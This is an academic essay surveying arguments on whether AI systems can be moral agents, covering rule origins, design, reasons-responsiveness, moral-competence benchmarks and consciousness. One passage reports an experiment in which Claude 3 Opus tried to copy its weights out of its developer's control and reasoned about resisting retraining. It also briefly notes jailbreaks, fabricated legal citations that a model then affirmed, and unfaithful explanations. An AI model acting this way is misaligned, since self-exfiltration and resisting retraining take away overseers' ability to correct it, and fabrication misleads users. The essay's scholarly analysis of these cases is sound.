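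Hew (2014), in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, offers a test that does not mention mental states. Patrick Hew begins with a mousetrap, which he thinks deserves neither praise nor blame, because other people supplied the rule by which it works. He generalises this by asking where a system got its rules, where the supplier got its own rules, and so on. Call the system $S$, a supplier of its rules $S'$, a supplier of that supplier's rules $S''$, and so on:

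$$S,\; S',\; S'',\; \dots,\; S^{(n)},\; S^{(n+1)},\; \dots$$

A system may have several suppliers, so there may be several chains. Under Hew's criterion, $S$ is not a moral agent if every chain reaches, after finitely many steps, a human $S^{(n+1)}$ outside all the systems before it.

The fixed-rule filter fails after one step, because a programmer wrote its rule. The learning filter changes its own rule for sorting mail, but it does so by following a learning program that a programmer wrote. A second chain leads directly to the woman, who marked messages as junk. Both chains end in people outside the learning filter, so it is not a moral agent.

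Hew says that all foreseeable technologies fail in this way. His closest precedent, *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, held that designers keep some responsibility even for a machine that can modify its own table of instructions. Hew adds that in foreseeable machines, the part that does the modifying stays as a human wrote it. In evolutionary computing, a program generates many possible solutions, keeps the better ones and varies them. Hew says this fails too, because a programmer specifies how the solutions vary and which survive.

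Hew argues that the human contribution does not fade when a person builds a machine that builds another machine, even after a thousand generations, because a mousetrap that comes from a long line of machines is still just a mousetrap. The human contribution would disappear if a later machine rewrote an earlier one so thoroughly that none of its original rules remained. Tracing the rules back would then lead around a loop of machines and never to a human. Hew says we do not know how to build such machines, but does not claim that they are impossible.

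The test is useful only if people pass it. Hew says that an adult in her right mind is one of the suppliers of her own rules, so there is a chain $S, S, S, \dots$ that never reaches anyone else. This seems right, since adults do revise their own principles. But he counts a person as a supplier of her own rules without asking what in her does the revising, whereas he divides a learning machine into a part that changes and a part that stays fixed. If we treated the model trained by Constitutional AI as Hew treats the adult, it would also be one of the suppliers of its own rules, because its judgements shape its later behaviour.

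If we instead divide the adult as Hew divides the machine, we find that she revises her principles with a brain she did not design. Its ability to learn depends on genes that came from natural selection, which her parents passed on but did not write. So she passes Hew's test only because this chain leads back to evolution and not to a programmer. It is not obvious why that should make her a moral agent. If lightning happened to assemble a mousetrap, no human would have supplied its rule, but it would deserve no more praise than any other mousetrap. Hew could accept this, since he offers only a way to rule things out. But if two systems work in exactly the same way, and one fails the test because a person made it, we need to know why its origin matters.

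### Does a language model commit itself to anything?

Keshet tries to identify what a language model lacks by looking at how it works. He argues that moral responsibility requires commitment, which is the ability to take one's acts as one's own and answer for them. An agent can do this only if its states are about things in a way that means something to the agent itself, which he calls *intrinsic intentionality*. If you think there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, you are mistaken. A thermometer that reads 22°C in a freezing room is merely faulty, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet thinks a language model's text is like the thermometer's reading.

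Keshet denies that sampling is choosing, because a random pick commits the model to nothing. He extends the point to models that generate intermediate reasoning before they answer. Some methods generate several solutions and keep the most common one, and Keshet says that this does not involve recognising any of them as supported by reasons. That is convincing for counting votes, but less clear when a model generates a step, then a sentence pointing out an error in it, and then a better step, because the content of that sentence affects what the model generates next.

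Keshet also says that training teaches a model to predict the next word of a text and does not involve sampling. This is true of the first stage of training, but developers usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. This does not show that the model has commitments, but it does mean the model has learned to do more than predict text. For example, a model rewarded for completing tasks may try several ways to complete one.

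Keshet replies to three philosophical objections. The first is that if Dennett's *intentional stance*, which predicts a system's behavior by ascribing beliefs to it, works for language models, we have no reason to deny that they are agents. Keshet answers that treating a system as if it had beliefs does not make them meaningful to the system. A follower of Dennett will ask what this extra meaning amounts to, since we also predict each other by ascribing beliefs. But the intentional stance works for many things, including chess programs, which we can predict well by assuming that they want to win. If this is enough for having a purpose, chess programs have purposes too, and we need some other way to tell which agents are moral agents.

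The second appeals to *functionalism*, the view that a state is a belief or desire because of its causal role, which Davenport's argument also relies on. Keshet answers that a system may match our inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. But functionalists, including Davenport, usually require more than matching inputs and outputs. Keshet would do better to argue that a language model's internal states are organised too differently from ours. To show this, he would have to examine what happens inside models, because the fact that they are trained on text does not establish it.

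The third appeals to *compatibilism*, the view that we can be free even if the past determines what we do, usually because we respond to reasons. Keshet accepts this view but says that language models do not recognise reasons or endorse what they generate. For example, a model may generate a claim that people ought to keep their promises and, in another conversation, a justification for breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two.

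People contradict themselves too, but they can notice it and change their minds. If we show a model both of its statements in one conversation, it can usually generate an attempt to reconcile them, but it cannot do this between conversations if it has no record of them. The secretary can say the next day that he was wrong to treat the warning as routine, while the language-model agent cannot take back its sentence about the message if it keeps nothing from the session. This makes it hard to see the agent's sentence as a commitment, but the difference depends on what engineers let the agent remember, not on whether it samples its words.

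### Genes, upbringing and design

The hardest reply to all of these arguments extends Davenport's point about upbringing by noting that our own purposes also came from outside us. Nobody chooses to like sugar or to fear falling. If a purpose isn't our own whenever someone or something else gave it to us, then nobody has purposes of their own.

In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) asks whether deliberate design matters to moral agency. He discusses Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä's view that a robot could have all the abilities a moral agent needs and still not be one, because its designers gave it its character. They compare this to manipulating a person, which undermines that person's autonomy, or self-government.

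Alfred Mele's story of Ann and Beth shows why manipulation seems to matter. Ann is a philosopher who loves working hard, while her colleague Beth is less hard-working and enjoys a varied life. Beth's dean arranges for scientists to change her values to match Ann's, and Beth, though surprised, fully endorses her new way of life. Many people think Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since they now have the same values, the difference must lie in how they came to have them.

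Unlike Beth, whose earlier values the scientists replaced, a designed agent has only ever had the values it was designed with. Mele's story of Ernie is closer to the case of a designed agent. Diana, who can predict everything that will happen in her universe, assembles a fertilised egg atom by atom so that Ernie, the man who grows from it, will do exactly what she wants. In a similar case by Derk Pereboom, neuroscientists program a man called Plum at the beginning of his life so that he often reasons selfishly. He later deliberates and decides to kill someone.

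Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson think that someone can be responsible despite all this. Frankfurt writes that "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts". John Martin Fischer thinks that someone whom neuroscientists manipulate as an adult may not be responsible, because the way he now makes decisions is not his own. But Fischer thinks that Ernie is responsible, and that Plum is too if the scientists programmed him from the start, because neither has ever had another way of making decisions.

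Gudmunsen disagrees with Fischer about Ernie and Plum. He proposes that you are not autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is its *causal source*, which is roughly the cause on which an outcome depends most reliably. If you decide to go home, your decision is normally the causal source of your doing so, even if a friend's remark helped to prompt it. Diana is the causal source of what Ernie does. Ordinary parents are not the causal source of most of what their children do as adults, because the children's own decisions, their evolved nature and chance have more influence. Someone whose parents indoctrinated him from birth may be an exception.

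On this proposal, design usually rules out autonomy, but not always. Gudmunsen thinks it rules out autonomy in every existing artificial system, and that the best hope for an autonomous one is to let artificial agents evolve, while taking great care that the designers do not end up controlling the result. Hew would not be satisfied if a programmer had chosen the rules by which the agents evolved.

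Gudmunsen's proposal explains why upbringing and design might differ, but it treats natural causes and people very differently. Mele thinks Beth would lose her autonomy even if an electrical storm, rather than the scientists, had changed her values in exactly the same way. Gudmunsen says she would keep it in that case because no other agent was involved, and he accepts that some people will find this odd. It does seem odd, because if our worry is that Beth lost her old values without having any say, it should not matter whether scientists or a storm caused the loss.

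Designers may also not always be the causal source of what their machines do. Gudmunsen points out that a designer who wanted a golf ball for use on the moon would change the materials to suit the weaker gravity, so the ball's behaviour reliably follows the designer's purpose. But the developers of the language-model agent did not want it to delete medical warnings. When it deleted one, its behaviour depended on the woman's instruction, the wording of the email, and text that many people had written for other reasons. Perhaps no single person's action was the causal source. This does not make the agent autonomous, but it means we cannot settle the matter just by pointing out that somebody designed it.

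Fischer's view seems more plausible. What happened to Beth is troubling because it replaced values she already had. A language model's initial training doesn't replace any existing values, so it is more like the creation of Ernie. If a model had values and its developers then trained it to have the opposite ones, that would be more like what happened to Beth.

### When a purpose is one's own

If the origin of a purpose does not decide whether it is borrowed, we can return to Taylor's idea that things matter to agents. Gudmunsen discusses Chomanski's example of artificial people whom programmers have designed to find their deepest fulfilment in serving humans. They would find it almost impossible to want any other career. Chomanski thinks creating them would be manipulative, and he may be right. But if a servant finds fulfilment in its work, the work matters to it. The servant has this purpose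 even if the programmers wronged it by choosing the purpose for it.

The secretary also takes on other people's purposes. Clearing the inbox was the woman's aim, and he adopted it because he wants to keep his job or likes to be useful. He could also give up that aim. If she asked him to delete evidence of a crime, he might refuse or resign. A language model can also refuse, as the example of the threatening letters shows, so refusing an instruction does not distinguish the secretary from the model.

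The two may differ in whether anything is at stake for them. If the woman becomes seriously ill, the secretary may lose his job or feel guilty. Even if he keeps his job and feels nothing, things can still go well or badly for him. We have no comparable reason to think that the outcome matters to the language-model agent. It may apologise when told what happened, but it would probably do so whether or not it cared, because it has learned from what people write, and people usually apologise in such situations.

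It is harder to say what it takes for something to matter to a being. It is not enough that things can go badly for it, since a tree does badly without water but does not mind. Persistently pursuing a goal is not enough either, since a thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without caring whether anyone is cold. If something can matter only to a being that can feel, then requiring a moral agent to have purposes of its own partly means requiring it to be conscious. Someone who rejects the requirement for purposes could argue that a moral agent does not need to care about anything, as long as it can recognise what other people need and act accordingly.

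## Whether a moral agent must grasp moral reasons

A fox in a henhouse has purposes. It wants the hens, and it changes its plan if it finds the door shut or hears a dog. But nobody thinks the fox does wrong when it kills them. It can probably tell that the hens are panicking, but their panic doesn't make it want to stop. A toddler who pushes a cup off a table is in some ways similar. If the cup hits her baby brother, his crying may upset her, but she cannot yet see that the danger to him was a reason to leave the cup alone.

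The political philosopher John Rawls imagined adults with a similar limitation. His "merely rational" agents may pursue their own ends well but do not recognise that other people's claims have any force of their own (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar 2026, *Artificial Persons*). Many philosophers conclude that a moral agent must be able to grasp moral reasons, which are considerations that count for or against an act, such as someone's pain or a promise.

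### Moral concepts, reasons-responsiveness and moral understanding

Grasping a moral reason involves several abilities, one of which is having moral concepts such as wrongness, fairness and cruelty. Having a moral concept takes more than using the word for it. A child who says "wrong" whenever an adult frowns has only a concept of what adults dislike. She is closer to having the concept of wrongness when she can think that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it.

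Another is reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons for and against an act and to act differently when they change. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed this idea in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They hold fixed the way someone actually came to act, such as ordinary deliberation, and ask what that process would have led to if there had been a good enough reason to do something else. The capacity comes in stronger and weaker forms:

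- **Strong:** whenever there was sufficient reason to act differently, the agent would recognise it and act on it.
- **Weak:** there is at least one possible situation in which the agent would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it.
- **Moderate:** the agent recognises reasons in a regular pattern that other people can make sense of, and some of these are moral reasons. It need not always act on them, as long as it would do so in at least one possible situation.

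The strong form requires too much of a responsible person, because we can still blame the secretary for reading a magazine at work when he knows he should be answering letters. The weak form requires too little. Imagine a man who would steal whatever the penalty, and even if the owner would starve, but would stop for a fine of exactly £500. That one exception is enough to pass the weak test, but he plainly does not understand why a fine is a reason not to steal. Fischer and Ravizza therefore settled on the moderate form.

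Moral understanding is a grasp of why something is right or wrong. Suppose the woman tells two assistants never to delete any message from the hospital. One just follows the rule. The other understands that she worries about missing something that affects her health, so he also keeps a message from the gas company about a leak, and would ask her whether to keep the hospital's car park survey. Both obey her, but only the second could have worked out what to do if she had forgotten to mention the hospital.

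Grasping moral reasons should not require too much explicit thought. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes it is wrong to do so. Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves praise because he responds to Jim's humanity, even though he would not describe it as a moral reason. If she is right, someone can act for a moral reason without thinking of the act as right.

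### Acting for a reason and acting in line with one

Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business. He does what honesty requires, so he acts in line with a moral reason, but he does not act for that reason. A shopkeeper who charges a fair price because he would hate to cheat a child acts for a moral reason.

To apply the distinction, suppose that all four mail handlers had kept the hospital's warning. The fixed-rule filter might have kept it because somebody had misspelt the drug's name. The learning filter might have kept it because it resembled messages the woman had often opened. Both would have done what the danger to her gave reason to do, but not because of the danger.

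We can find out what a handler is responding to by changing one fact at a time in the original story, in which each handler deletes the warning. In one version, the woman's sister sends the warning instead of the hospital. In another, the hospital adds that one more tablet could kill her.

| Handler | Her sister sends the warning | One more tablet could kill her |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule filter | Deletes it, because the drug's name is still there | Deletes it for the same reason |
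| Learning filter | Probably keeps it, because she never marks her sister's messages as junk | May keep or delete it, depending on which words have appeared in her junk mail |
| Language-model agent | Probably keeps it, because personal mail is not a routine notice | Probably keeps it |
| Secretary | Keeps it, because he does not throw away family letters | Keeps it if he reads that far |

Three of the handlers respond differently when the sender changes, but we learn little from this about whether they respond to the danger, which is the same whoever writes. The change in the danger is more informative. The secretary responds to it because he knows what death is and that the woman would want to avoid it. The learning filter, if it responds at all, does so because of which words she has marked as junk before.

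The language-model agent might be reacting to alarming words in the same way. To check, we could test it on messages whose wording doesn't match the danger. The hospital might write only that "the tablets you collected on Monday came from the batch we mentioned in March", when its March letter had said that the batch was contaminated. An advertiser might write "Deadly deals, last chance!" An agent built on a current language model would probably keep the first message and delete the second if it could read the March letter. It would then be responding to the danger even when the wording changes, which neither filter can do.

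Even so, the agent might respond to the danger only because its instructions make danger relevant. The secretary may also be acting from self-interest, like Kant's shopkeeper, since he could lose his job. To find out, we would ask whether he would still keep the warning if he could delete it without anyone ever knowing. We can try a similar test on the agent, but first we need to consider two arguments that no such test could succeed, because systems of its kind cannot respond to moral reasons at all.

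### The argument from optimisation

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that systems built by optimisation cannot respond to norms, however capable they become. The argument concerns language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of the model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences as a single score, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

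A norm, for Sarma, differs from a rule. A rule lists what to avoid, whereas a norm such as "do not assert what you lack evidence for" applies to situations that no list foresaw. Sarma claims that a system can follow norms only if it has two features:

- **Incommensurability:** it treats some boundaries as beyond trading, whatever it could gain by crossing them.
- **Apophatic responsiveness:** it has an internal alarm that stops what it is doing when a boundary is under threat, without first calculating whether stopping would pay.

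A single score seems to exclude both. We can write Sarma's main example as a formula:

$$R(y) = 100\,A(y) + S(y)$$

Here $y$ is an answer, $A(y)$ is 1 if the answer is accurate and 0 if it is not, and $S(y)$ is how much it satisfies the user. A system that maximises $R$ will give a false answer whenever that answer scores over 100 points more on satisfaction than any accurate one. Sarma says that such a system never really stops, because a refusal is one more possible answer, which the system gives when it scores highest.

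The formula does not imply that satisfaction will ever outweigh accuracy. If satisfaction can only range from 0 to 10, the accurate answer always scores higher, so a system can measure both values on one scale and never sacrifice accuracy. Sarma also considers *lexicographic* ordering, which ranks options by one value first and uses another only to break ties, as a dictionary uses second letters when the first letters match. Sarma replies that such a system must have a threshold at which it switches from the first value to the second. Some practical versions have one, but a strict ordering does not, because the second value never counts against the first.

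More importantly, the score is used in training, and the finished model does not normally use it when responding to people. Similarly, a teacher who gives each essay a single mark may still produce a pupil who would never copy. Sarma replies that trained refusals are only weighted tendencies, and points to "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks show that many refusals are fragile, but not that every possible result of training must be fragile.

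Sarma expects the objection that the argument would also rule out people, and distinguishes optimising in one's behaviour from being an optimiser through and through. Evolution selected our ancestors for how many descendants they left, but it did not make us maximise descendants, since people use contraception. It gave us mechanisms that now work in their own way, including an ability to override our impulses. This is a good answer, but the same can be said of a language model. Training selected its weights for a high score and left behind mechanisms that now work in their own way, so the answer exempts both people and models from the argument or exempts neither.

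Sarma also says that a system whose boundaries give way under enough pressure never had boundaries, only strong preferences. But most honest people would lie to save a child's life, and some would lie for a large enough bribe. Sarma answers that people keep the capacity to refuse even when they do not use it. Yet Sarma concedes that outside observers can establish only that the required mechanism is absent, not that it is present, and takes a model's predictable failures as proof of absence. People fail predictably too, for example by flattering their employers. A utilitarian who thinks that we may trade any value for enough of another may be mistaken about ethics, but she is surely a moral agent.

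The alarm is easier to build than Sarma suggests. Sarma contrasts an autopilot, which supposedly carries on smoothly when its instruments contradict each other, with a pilot who realises that she must stop relying on them. But airliner autopilots can switch themselves off in this situation, as the one on Air France Flight 447 did in 2009 when its airspeed readings became inconsistent. Nobody would say that it grasped a reason. Sarma would probably answer that it detected only a mismatch in the data and no violation of a norm, but this answer relies on the ability to recognise norms, which the alarm was supposed to help explain.

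Sarma's examples are still worrying. In the American case of *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers submitted a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. When they asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real, it said they were. This suggests that the system did not respond to its lack of evidence. But the lawyers were able to respond to norms, and they did not check a law library either, so a failure of this kind does not by itself show that an agent lacks that ability.

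### The argument from Turing's halting problem

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) argues that a machine cannot be a moral agent if it has inferred its moral principles from data. He thinks a moral agent must be able to decide in every situation, and in time to act. He describes moral reasoning as asking whether an action has a moral property, such as being permissible, and whether the action is consistent with all the agent's earlier moral commitments.

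His argument relies on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run for ever. If such a checker existed, we could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops if the checker predicts it will stop and stops if the checker predicts it will loop. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no perfect checker can exist.

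Passamonti imagines a drone that has learned to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. It has locked on to an airbase when civilians gather there as human shields, and it must decide whether to continue or abort. If its calculation never ends, it will hit the base because it failed to decide. By Turing's result, no "Moral Checking Machine" could rule this out in advance. Passamonti concludes that the drone is not a moral agent.

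The argument misapplies Turing's result, which is that no checker can determine for every program whether it will stop. We can still know this for some programs. A program that counts down from ten will stop. A standard language model performs a fixed number of calculations for each word it produces, so if its developers limit it to 1,000 words, it will stop too. Passamonti thinks that learned principles are the problem because we cannot read them in the machine's data. But we can know that a neural network will finish its calculation without understanding anything it has learned. It may be harder to show this for a handwritten program with complicated loops.

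Designers can also program the drone to abort if it has not decided within two seconds. Passamonti might object that it would then abort without making a moral decision. But soldiers follow rules such as "if in doubt, hold fire", and we do not think this stops them from being moral agents.

The requirement would also rule out people. Passamonti says that a human operator would always decide, even if only to carry on, but he gives no evidence for this. People panic, freeze and faint, and nobody can guarantee in advance that a particular officer will reach a decision in every possible emergency. Someone who once froze over a decision is still a moral agent. If the brain works like a computer, as Davenport believes, Turing's result applies to brains as well as to drones. If it does not, we would still need an argument that it always reaches a decision.

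### Acting from principles

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject the conclusion of both arguments and argue that machines could respond to moral reasons. They start from Rawls's political conception of the person, on which someone counts as a full and equal member of society if they have two *moral powers*. One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them, and act from them "and not merely in accordance with" them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of what is good for oneself. The sense of justice matters most here, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think it amounts to a general ability to judge and act in light of moral norms.

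Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see little difficulty about understanding and applying principles, because Rawls expects only the working knowledge that ordinary citizens have. Acting from principles is harder, since it seems to depend on a motive that we cannot observe. On their reading, Rawls cared about it because he worried about citizens who obey fair rules while it suits them and abandon them once they have enough power to do better. Because the problem with such citizens is that their commitment is fragile, they propose that acting from a principle means keeping to it reliably in a wide range of circumstances, including those in which breaking it would benefit the agent.

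On this account we could test machines more thoroughly than we can test people. We could place the same system in a simulated vote many times, sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, and see whether it supports fair terms in both positions. We could also change its internal states and observe which premises its conclusions depend on. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar admit that a system might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently afterwards. But they cite Kant's remark that we can never be certain of our own motives. They think it would be unfair to demand proof from machines that we cannot give about ourselves.

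Reliability alone is not enough, however. A cashier with a horror of touching other people's money would never steal, even when no one was watching. But if a customer dropped his wallet, she would leave it on the floor. Someone who was honest out of respect for the customer's property would hand it back. We notice the difference only in cases where the same principle calls for a different act.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar can accept this, because they also require an agent to apply its principles to new cases. But one mechanism they suggest, software that monitors a system and intercepts any action that would break the rules, resembles the cashier's horror. It could stop a model from ever sending a threatening letter even if the model saw nothing wrong with threats. Sarma's objection that such a filter manages a system from outside seems right here, even though the general argument about optimisation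 fails.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see no conceptual obstacle to an artificial system having both moral powers, but they do not think any current system has them. They doubt that a language model by itself ever will, and they expect developers would have to build such a system deliberately. One reason is that Rawls's powers belong to someone who exercises them over a complete life, whereas a session with a language model may last only minutes. They do say that the best current models "already exhibit considerable normative competence", citing the models' ability to explain the main moral theories at a graduate level, pick out what matters morally in new cases, and judge more consistently across different wordings than typical human subjects.

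### Is weak reasons-responsiveness enough?

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, proposes a weaker requirement. She says that weak reasons-responsiveness is sufficient for both human and artificial agents, and that current language models arguably show some of it already. Developers train these models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these aims often conflict. For example, if a friend asks for your opinion of his mediocre novel, you cannot be both completely honest and as encouraging as he would like, so you have to find a compromise that suits him and the situation. Sekatskaya thinks that a model could not handle many such requests by a fixed procedure, so it must keep track of what its users have reason to want. She asks why a system that can respond to other people's reasons could not respond to reasons of its own.

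She also cites a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues on Claude 3 Opus, a language model made by Anthropic. In one setting, the model tried to copy its weights out of the company's control 35% to 80% of the time, compared with 0.5% in a baseline where it had no new information about how the company meant to retrain it. The model also generated private reasoning about the risk that training would change its values.

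This is good evidence that a model's behavior can depend on considerations and not only on surface wording. But these considerations need not be moral. A confidence trickster is excellent at tracking what other people want, and he adjusts his story to every doubt his victim raises. Sekatskaya is mainly asking what makes something an agent that can act freely, and the trickster may be a fair example of one. A moral agent, however, must be able to respond to the fact that an act would hurt someone, and the weak form does not require this.

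The word "recognise" is also a problem. Suppose the fixed-rule filter is changed to keep any message containing the word "ambulance". In at least one situation where there is sufficient reason to keep a message about a drug, the filter now keeps it. If doing the right thing in that situation is enough for recognising the reason, the filter is weakly reasons-responsive. Sekatskaya would deny this, since she describes reasons-responsiveness as thinking and planning in terms of reasons. But then her standard depends mostly on what she means by thinking in terms of reasons, not on how often the agent gets things right.

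Fischer and Ravizza's moderate reasons-responsiveness is a better standard for moral agency. It requires a pattern of responses to reasons, including moral ones, that makes sense, so a single lucky case does not count. Researchers can also test, at least in part, whether language models meet this standard by giving the models many cases that differ in a single relevant fact.

### Measuring moral competence

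In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that researchers mainly tested morality in language models by checking whether the models agreed with human judgements about carefully prepared scenarios. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues explain why agreement is not enough by comparing ethics with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer arithmetic questions would still be bad at arithmetic, because it would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller.

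Kilov and colleagues divided moral competence into five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, weighting them, giving reasons why they matter, reaching an overall judgement, and noticing what further information is needed. In their first experiment, they gave 12 short scenarios from earlier studies to six language models and 22 non-philosophers. For each scenario, they kept the fullest and most persuasive human answer. They showed pairs of answers to 590 assessors, who chose the better one for each of the five abilities.

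To analyse the choices, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength $\beta$. If the human answers have a strength of 0, the chance that an assessor prefers a particular language model's answer to the human one is

$$P = \frac{e^{\beta}}{1 + e^{\beta}}$$

The table shows the models that did significantly better than the human answers, and what the highest strength means as a percentage.

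| Ability | Models that beat the human answers | Highest $\beta$ | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant features | GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.33 | 58% |
| Weighting them | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.28 | 57% |
| Giving reasons | GPT-4o | 0.18 | 54% |
| Reaching a judgement | Llama 3.3 | 0.20 | 55% |
| Noticing missing information | DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.22 | 55% |

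No model's answers were rated significantly worse than the human answers on any ability. But the models' advantages were small, since assessors would still prefer the human answer to the best model's about four times in ten. The scenarios may also have been in the models' training data, because they all came from published work. And the assessors judged which answer looked better, which need not reflect better thinking.

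Kilov and colleagues identify a further problem with short scenarios. Whoever wrote them had already left out everything that does not matter, so the models had much less to sort through. In a second experiment, they used 12 new scenarios that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, and several of the models now did significantly worse than people at finding what mattered. The new task is closer to the work of a mail handler, who might find the hospital's warning in the middle of a long message about visiting hours and parking.

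Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite this result in a footnote, but it is in tension with their claim that current models can pick out what matters in new cases. The disagreement may arise partly because the experiment used models from 2024 and early 2025, which stronger ones have since replaced. Repeating the second experiment with recent models would show whether the weakness remains.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) assessed 13 models using a scale of moral development that derives from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. At the lowest stages, people justify their actions by reward and punishment, and at the highest, Stages 5 and 6, by rights and universal principles. The models overwhelmingly gave justifications at the two highest stages, regardless of their size or the wording of the request, whereas most people do not reason this way. Some models gave justifications that did not match the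 actions they chose. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests that models learn to sound morally mature during training, though it presents this as an inference from correlations, not a proven cause.

The mismatch between stated reasons and actions is more informative than the high stages. A student who has just read Kant may also talk often about universal principles. But if someone's stated reasons regularly favor one action and she does another, we begin to doubt that those reasons guide her.

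### Changing what does not matter

A being that grasps a moral reason should also ignore facts that have no moral significance. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), Oh and Demberg tested this by changing how they presented moral choices to language models. They found that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could strongly affect the answers. They concluded that the order and labels of the options had distorted earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models, and that those findings therefore do not hold.

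The wording of a moral dilemma can influence people's answers too, and moderate reasons-responsiveness allows some errors of this kind. But if a label affects a judgement as much as the number of people who would die, there is little reason to think the judgement is based on the deaths. Researchers therefore need to compare the sizes of the two effects as well as count the correct answers.

A proposal that Haas and colleagues published in *Nature* in February 2026, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, calls for tests of roughly this kind. It distinguishes *moral performance*, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. This is close to the distinction between acting in line with a reason and acting for one. The roadmap names three difficulties:

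- **The facsimile problem:** a model may imitate moral reasoning without reasoning morally.
- **Moral multidimensionality:** the right answer often depends on many considerations at once, moral and non-moral, and on the context.
- **Moral pluralism:** people in different places reasonably hold different moral views, so a model that people use all over the world cannot simply copy one group's answers.

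Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial tests, which try to expose an imitation, with confirmatory tests, which look for positive signs of competence. Their main interest is practical. According to an article from UAB, a co-author's university, they argue that evidence of competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale, for example if a hospital used it to help allocate organs for transplant.

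### What a correct answer can show

A single correct answer to a moral question shows very little, because the model may have seen the question before or learned the usual answer from similar ones. A long series of correct answers to new cases shows much more, especially if each case differs from the last in one morally relevant fact and the answers change when they should. Such a record is hard to explain unless something in the model keeps track of those facts.

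The record still consists of answers, and, as Stahl pointed out about the Moral Turing Test, good answers about ethics are little evidence of good behaviour. If we asked the language-model agent whether it is acceptable to delete a medical warning, its answer would almost certainly be no, but it deleted one anyway. Similarly, the secretary knew that medical warnings matter but did not notice that he was looking at one. Tests therefore need to include situations in which a model has to notice the moral question without being prompted, while doing something else.

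Asking an agent for its reasons does not settle whether it grasps them either. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites work by Turpin and colleagues in which a model's explanation omitted a bias in the prompt that had influenced its answer. The paper proposes challenging each step of an argument with critical questions, reasoning that an imitation should fail when someone attacks the particular inference it relies on. This would catch a model that has only memorised a conclusion. However, it might fail a good nurse who knows what a patient needs but defends her decisions badly, and pass a clever lawyer who believes none of what he says.

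Looking inside a model could help close this gap. If researchers found an internal state that represents the danger to the woman, and changing that state alone changed whether the agent kept the message, they would have direct evidence that the danger made the difference. That would be strong evidence that the agent acts on the danger as a reason, at least in the sense Howells-Whitaker and Lazar have in mind.

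A psychopath may know which acts other people consider wrong, explain why, and accurately predict how much a victim will suffer, yet not care about any of it. Philosophers disagree about whether he grasps moral reasons but does not care about them, or fails to grasp them because he does not care. If the second view is right, and if caring requires feeling something, even a machine that answered every moral question correctly and acted on its answers might not grasp moral reasons unless it was conscious.

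## Whether a moral agent must be conscious

A psychopath may feel nothing for his victims but still has feelings, such as boredom or a headache, whereas a machine may have none at all. Whether this would stop it from being a moral agent depends partly on what we mean by "conscious", which philosophers use in more than one sense.

### Feeling something and having access to it

A state is *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like to be in it, as Thomas Nagel put it. The pain you feel when you touch a hot pan is phenomenally conscious. A state is *access conscious*, a term from Ned Block, if its content is available to other mental processes, such as memory and reasoning. You have access to the information that the pan is hot if you can use it to warn your sister.

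Functioning and conscious experience usually occur together in people, so philosophers separate them with an imaginary case. A *philosophical zombie* functions exactly as a person does but has no experiences. When it touches a hot pan, it pulls its hand away, swears and warns its sister, but it feels no pain.

*Sentience*, in the narrower sense used here, is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A being that saw colours and shapes but never enjoyed or disliked anything would be phenomenally conscious without being sentient.

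Semler treats access consciousness as plainly necessary for moral agency. The secretary could hardly decide what to do about the hospital's warning if he couldn't use its content in his reasoning. The dispute is about phenomenal consciousness, which is what "conscious" means from here on.

### Himma's argument

In 2009, Himma argued that moral agency presupposes consciousness. We can set out his argument in five steps:

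1. A moral agent is accountable for its behaviour under moral standards.
2. Only something that can choose its acts freely and knows right from wrong is accountable.
3. Both of these capacities presuppose consciousness.
4. Therefore only a conscious being can be a moral agent.
5. Therefore an artificial agent can be a moral agent only if it can be conscious.

Himma regards the first two steps as fairly uncontroversial. He says that to choose freely, you must at least be the direct cause of your own behaviour. If someone injects you with a drug that makes you uncontrollably angry, you have not freely chosen what you do next. Knowing right from wrong involves being able to understand moral concepts, grasp basic principles, see which facts make a principle relevant, and apply it correctly to clear cases, for example by recognising that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to a person.

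He admits that none of these conditions mentions consciousness, so the argument depends on the third step. He supports that step mainly by arguing that it makes sense to praise or punish only beings that can feel things like pride and shame.

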